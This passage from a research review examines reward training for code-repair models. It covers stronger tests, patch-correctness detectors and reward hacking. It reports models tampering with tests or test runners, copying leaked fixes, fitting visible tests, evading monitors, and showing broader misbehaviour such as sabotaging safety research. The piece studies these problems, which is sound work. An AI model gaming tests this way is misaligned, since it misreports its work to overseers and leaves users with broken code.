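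Liu and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They had a language model strengthen the tests for the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, using the reference patch as a guide. To avoid making the tests too strict, each new check had to follow from the bug report or the project's established behavior. The new tests also had to pass on the reference patch and fail on the faulty code. This worked for 4,909 tasks.

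One task involved doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code examples in documentation. The requested change was to let it search whole folders. A patch that looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst` passed the original tests, even though users can choose other extensions. It failed the strengthened tests, which included a custom extension.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. By step 250, the stronger tests had also cut the share of training tasks that the model appeared to have mastered from 40.9% to 29.0%, presumably because they rejected some false successes.

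Each version was apparently trained only once, but the 3.6-point gap is larger than the variation of roughly 2 points between similar runs elsewhere in the study. The gap is good evidence that better tests make a better reward. It doesn't show how many shortcuts the new tests blocked, since the researchers checked that directly on only 20 tasks.

A strengthened test can carry over quirks from the reference used to create it, as in Yu and colleagues' 53 problems and RewardRepair's generated tests. A test that reproduces the bug can also misjudge other patches. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, runs generated tests on many different patches for each problem. The best system's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference for 59.3% of problems, but they also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9.2%. The benchmark judges correctness by the official tests,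 which contain errors too.

A single well-chosen input can still catch many wrong repairs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed changes after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs in their collection. Adding one input based on the update's release notes cut that to 6.5%, and the tests rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

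The same method worked less well on a stronger model. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, so its figures are uncertain, but its mistakes were harder to catch. The study also got the right answers by running the old program on the old software, which wouldn't work in ordinary bug repair because the old program contains the bug.

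### Can software detect overfitting patches?

An accurate automatic detector of incorrect patches would avoid the need for better tests. Williams and colleagues tried six detectors that don't use a reference patch. Some run extra tests, some analyze the code, and others learn from labeled patches. The researchers compared how many patches a developer would have to inspect before finding a correct one. Picking patches at random did better than the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector.

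Two detectors show the trade-off. Out of 100 plausible patches from RepairLLaMA, about 37 are correct and 63 overfit. At the measured error rates, they would accept the following:

| Detector | Correct patches accepted (of 37) | Overfitting patches accepted (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, which asks a language model | 14 | 14 |
| Invalidator, which analyzes how the program runs | 33 | 55 |

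If the reward also required a patch to pass LLM4PatchCorrect, more than 60% of correct repairs would not earn it. With Invalidator instead, most correct repairs would earn the reward, but so would nearly all overfitting patches.

Filtering out bad patches also doesn't produce correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, which checks patched programs for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, but adding it to a repair tool produced only one more correct repair. With another filter, PATCH-SIM, the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct fell from 176 to 127. A newer method, PRISM, raised it to 185.

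Several of these detectors also became less accurate on patches from a repair tool they hadn't been designed around. Reward training would make this worse, because the model's patches change throughout training, and each update makes the model more likely to produce wrong patches that the detector accepts.

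## Do models learn to pass the tests without repairing the bug?

Models trained with a test reward learn to pass the tests without repairing the bug if their environment allows it. In one study, more than half of a model's passing sessions on SWE-bench Verified involved a shortcut. Penalizing shortcuts during training removed nearly all of those the researchers could recognize. Cross-entropy gives a model no incentive to look for shortcuts, but the model learns to copy any in its training data. Later reward training can turn a rare copied shortcut into the model's usual behavior.

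Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. In code repair, a model can change the tests or the software that runs them, write code that fits only the test cases it can see, or find the existing fix somewhere in its environment and copy it. A copied fix may be correct, so stronger tests can't catch it. But a model that learns to search for answers hasn't learned to debug, and searching won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

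The patch alone often doesn't show whether a model hacked the reward. For example, the model could have written the overfitting patch `int best = -3;` by mistake, or it could have copied the value from the test. Researchers therefore examine the whole session, including the files the model opened and the commands it ran.

### How often it happens in training

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had an automated reviewer check training sessions of its Qwen-Turbo model on tasks built from real GitHub fixes. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and disabled network access where a task didn't need it. 60.0% of the sessions passed the tests.

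| Behavior | Share of sessions | Pass rate in those sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix externally | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

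Pass rates were above average only for the two behaviors in which the model looks for an existing answer. The correlations between the behaviors and success are all weak, from -0.11 to +0.05. The team interprets the low pass rates for the other behaviors as a sign that cleaning the environment had made those behaviors less effective.

Another explanation is that the model takes shortcuts mostly on hard bugs. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM in an environment from which the fixes had been removed. Nearly every model still tried to find the existing fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. A shortcut can therefore have a low average pass rate even if it helps on every bug, as in this made-up example:

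| | Passes with the shortcut | Passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Hard bug | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Both | 25 of 60 (42%) | 86 of 140 (61%) |

GRPO compares attempts at the same bug, so it would reinforce the shortcut on both bugs here, even though sessions that used the shortcut passed less often overall. The low pass rates in the Qwen data are therefore not evidence that training would discourage those behaviors.

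### Penalizing shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to the training. It checks each session's commands, network use and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and any match triggers a penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads new sessions, especially those that passed, and adds any new shortcuts to the list.

The table compares models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. A clean pass is one the monitor didn't flag, and the ordinary test score counts both clean and flagged passes.

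| Benchmark | Flagged passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The average clean pass rate rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the ordinary test score fell by about 8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at test scores would have chosen the model that hacked more. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training, although the test score could keep rising.

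The 20-point gain in clean passes probably overstates the improvement in repair skill. The unmonitored model got no credit for a flagged pass, even if it could have repaired the bug. The same monitor determined both the training penalty and the final score, so passes that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as clean. Updating the list reduces this risk, but an independent check of the unflagged passes would be better evidence.

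### Cleaning the environment

Another remedy is to close, before training, the loopholes that let a model pass the tests without repairing the bug. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest language models, identifies leaked solutions as a recurring problem in repair training. The developers removed leftover build files and later project history, and blocked network access to published fixes. They then had a separate agent look for remaining loopholes. It found many, and they repeated the cleaning until it found no more.

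During training, a grading model read the sessions on most coding tasks and set the reward to zero if it confirmed that a patch depended on a leaked answer. Suppose a group of eight sessions has two genuine repairs, two patches that pass by using a leaked answer, and four failures. Subtracting the group's average reward gives all four passing patches an advantage of +0.5. Setting the reward for the two leaked-answer patches to zero changes their advantage to -0.25 and raises that of the genuine repairs to +0.75, so the correction reinforces genuine repairs more strongly as well as discouraging the use of leaked answers.

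Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of sessions throughout training, which used about 25,000 sessions per step across coding and other tasks. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only hacks the grader could confirm. The report compares training runs with and without the grading model but doesn't give their hacking rates, so it's unclear how much each safeguard reduced hacking.

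An audit in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to clean an environment completely. The researchers trained a model on 147 environments, including several public repair collections, and audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Scripts searched the logs for suspicious file access, leaked answers and unusual clusters of identical scores, and the researchers confirmed each finding in the original logs. They made 305 fixes to the environments during the run. Sixty environments had revealed part of the reference answer to the model.

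When the researchers closed one loophole, the model often used another. After they cleaned the project histories in one repair collection, the model instead obtained the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions, compared with 0.05 in the rest.

Some of the leaks were in data that other studies had used. SWE-Gym left the developers' fixes where an agent could find them. Agents trained on SWE-Gym could have used this leak, though BoostAPR couldn't have, because it doesn't explore the project. Zarov and colleagues also found the finished code in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks. Those may not be the tasks that Xiaomi used in its own training, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a collection has no loopholes.

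### What imitation copies and reward amplifies

A model that imitated its training data perfectly would produce hacks, like any other wrong fixes, only as often as they appear in that data. Reward training can keep increasing the share of hacks beyond that rate if they pass the tests more reliably than correct repairs do.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the puzzle or the code that checks the answer. The researchers can compute the true result exactly, so they know when a model has cheated.

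In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on 15,599 puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first. After reinforcement learning, however, one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked 96% of the puzzles. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had made it better at solving the puzzles honestly.

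GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this growth. If a model hacks in 1.2% of its attempts, about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one hack. When the other seven attempts fail, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. Training also reinforces the hack much more consistently, because the same hack works on every puzzle while each puzzle needs a different correct solution.

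When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that the copied examples caused the later hacking in that model.

Models can also learn to exploit loopholes during reward training without seeing examples. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with rewards alone learned to hack, and one of them did so on about 60% of puzzles. Other models barely hacked even after seeing the contaminated data. Filtering the data is therefore useful but not always enough. The puzzles are much simpler than repair, and most repair systems keep the official tests where the model can't edit them.

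Training data for repair models also contains patches that passed the tests without correctly fixing the bug. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined successful SWE-smith sessions used for supervised training. Rajan ran 873 patches from these sessions alongside the reference fixes on additional inputs, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A language model then judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. Two other collections had lower rates, 5.4% of 485 patches in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Open-SWE-Traces.

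Many of these patches may contain unintentional mistakes, but a few check for the test's specific inputs and return the expected answers. Language models made all the final judgments, and two reviews of the SWE-smith patches agreed only moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, selecting patches that pass the tests isn't enough to keep hacks out of cross-entropy training data.

Comparisons between released models also fit this account. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3, which had mainly supervised training after pretraining, hacked 0.4–0.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, hacked 12–16% of the time. Their training differed in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

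A model taught not to hack before reward training can still learn to hack. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it with rewards in hackable coding environments and compared it with a version trained without the rules. They tested both on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so passing usually means hacking. On contest problems, the hacking rate of the version without the rules rose from 3% to 38%. The version with the rules also learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks.

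### Does hacking spread to other behavior?

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that models can learn to pass tests without doing the task. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic gave models information about possible hacks, either in training documents or in the prompt, then trained them with rewards in coding environments where the hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to hack, but it doesn't start behaving badly in other settings.

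Follow-up studies disagree about how general this is. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models on contest problems and found that hacking was common but its spread was inconsistent. In the runs where the models learned about hacks from documents, the average rate of misaligned behavior reached 12.8%, mostly because of one test in which the model could frame a colleague. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread and the benefit of inoculation prompting with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five training runs for each condition, whereas Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on their models. Jose and Stastny also found that first training the model on documents that presented hacking as acceptable made the later misbehavior worse. Both follow-ups used contest problems with a few known loopholes, so it's unclear how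 often this spread occurs when a model learns to hack while repairing real projects.
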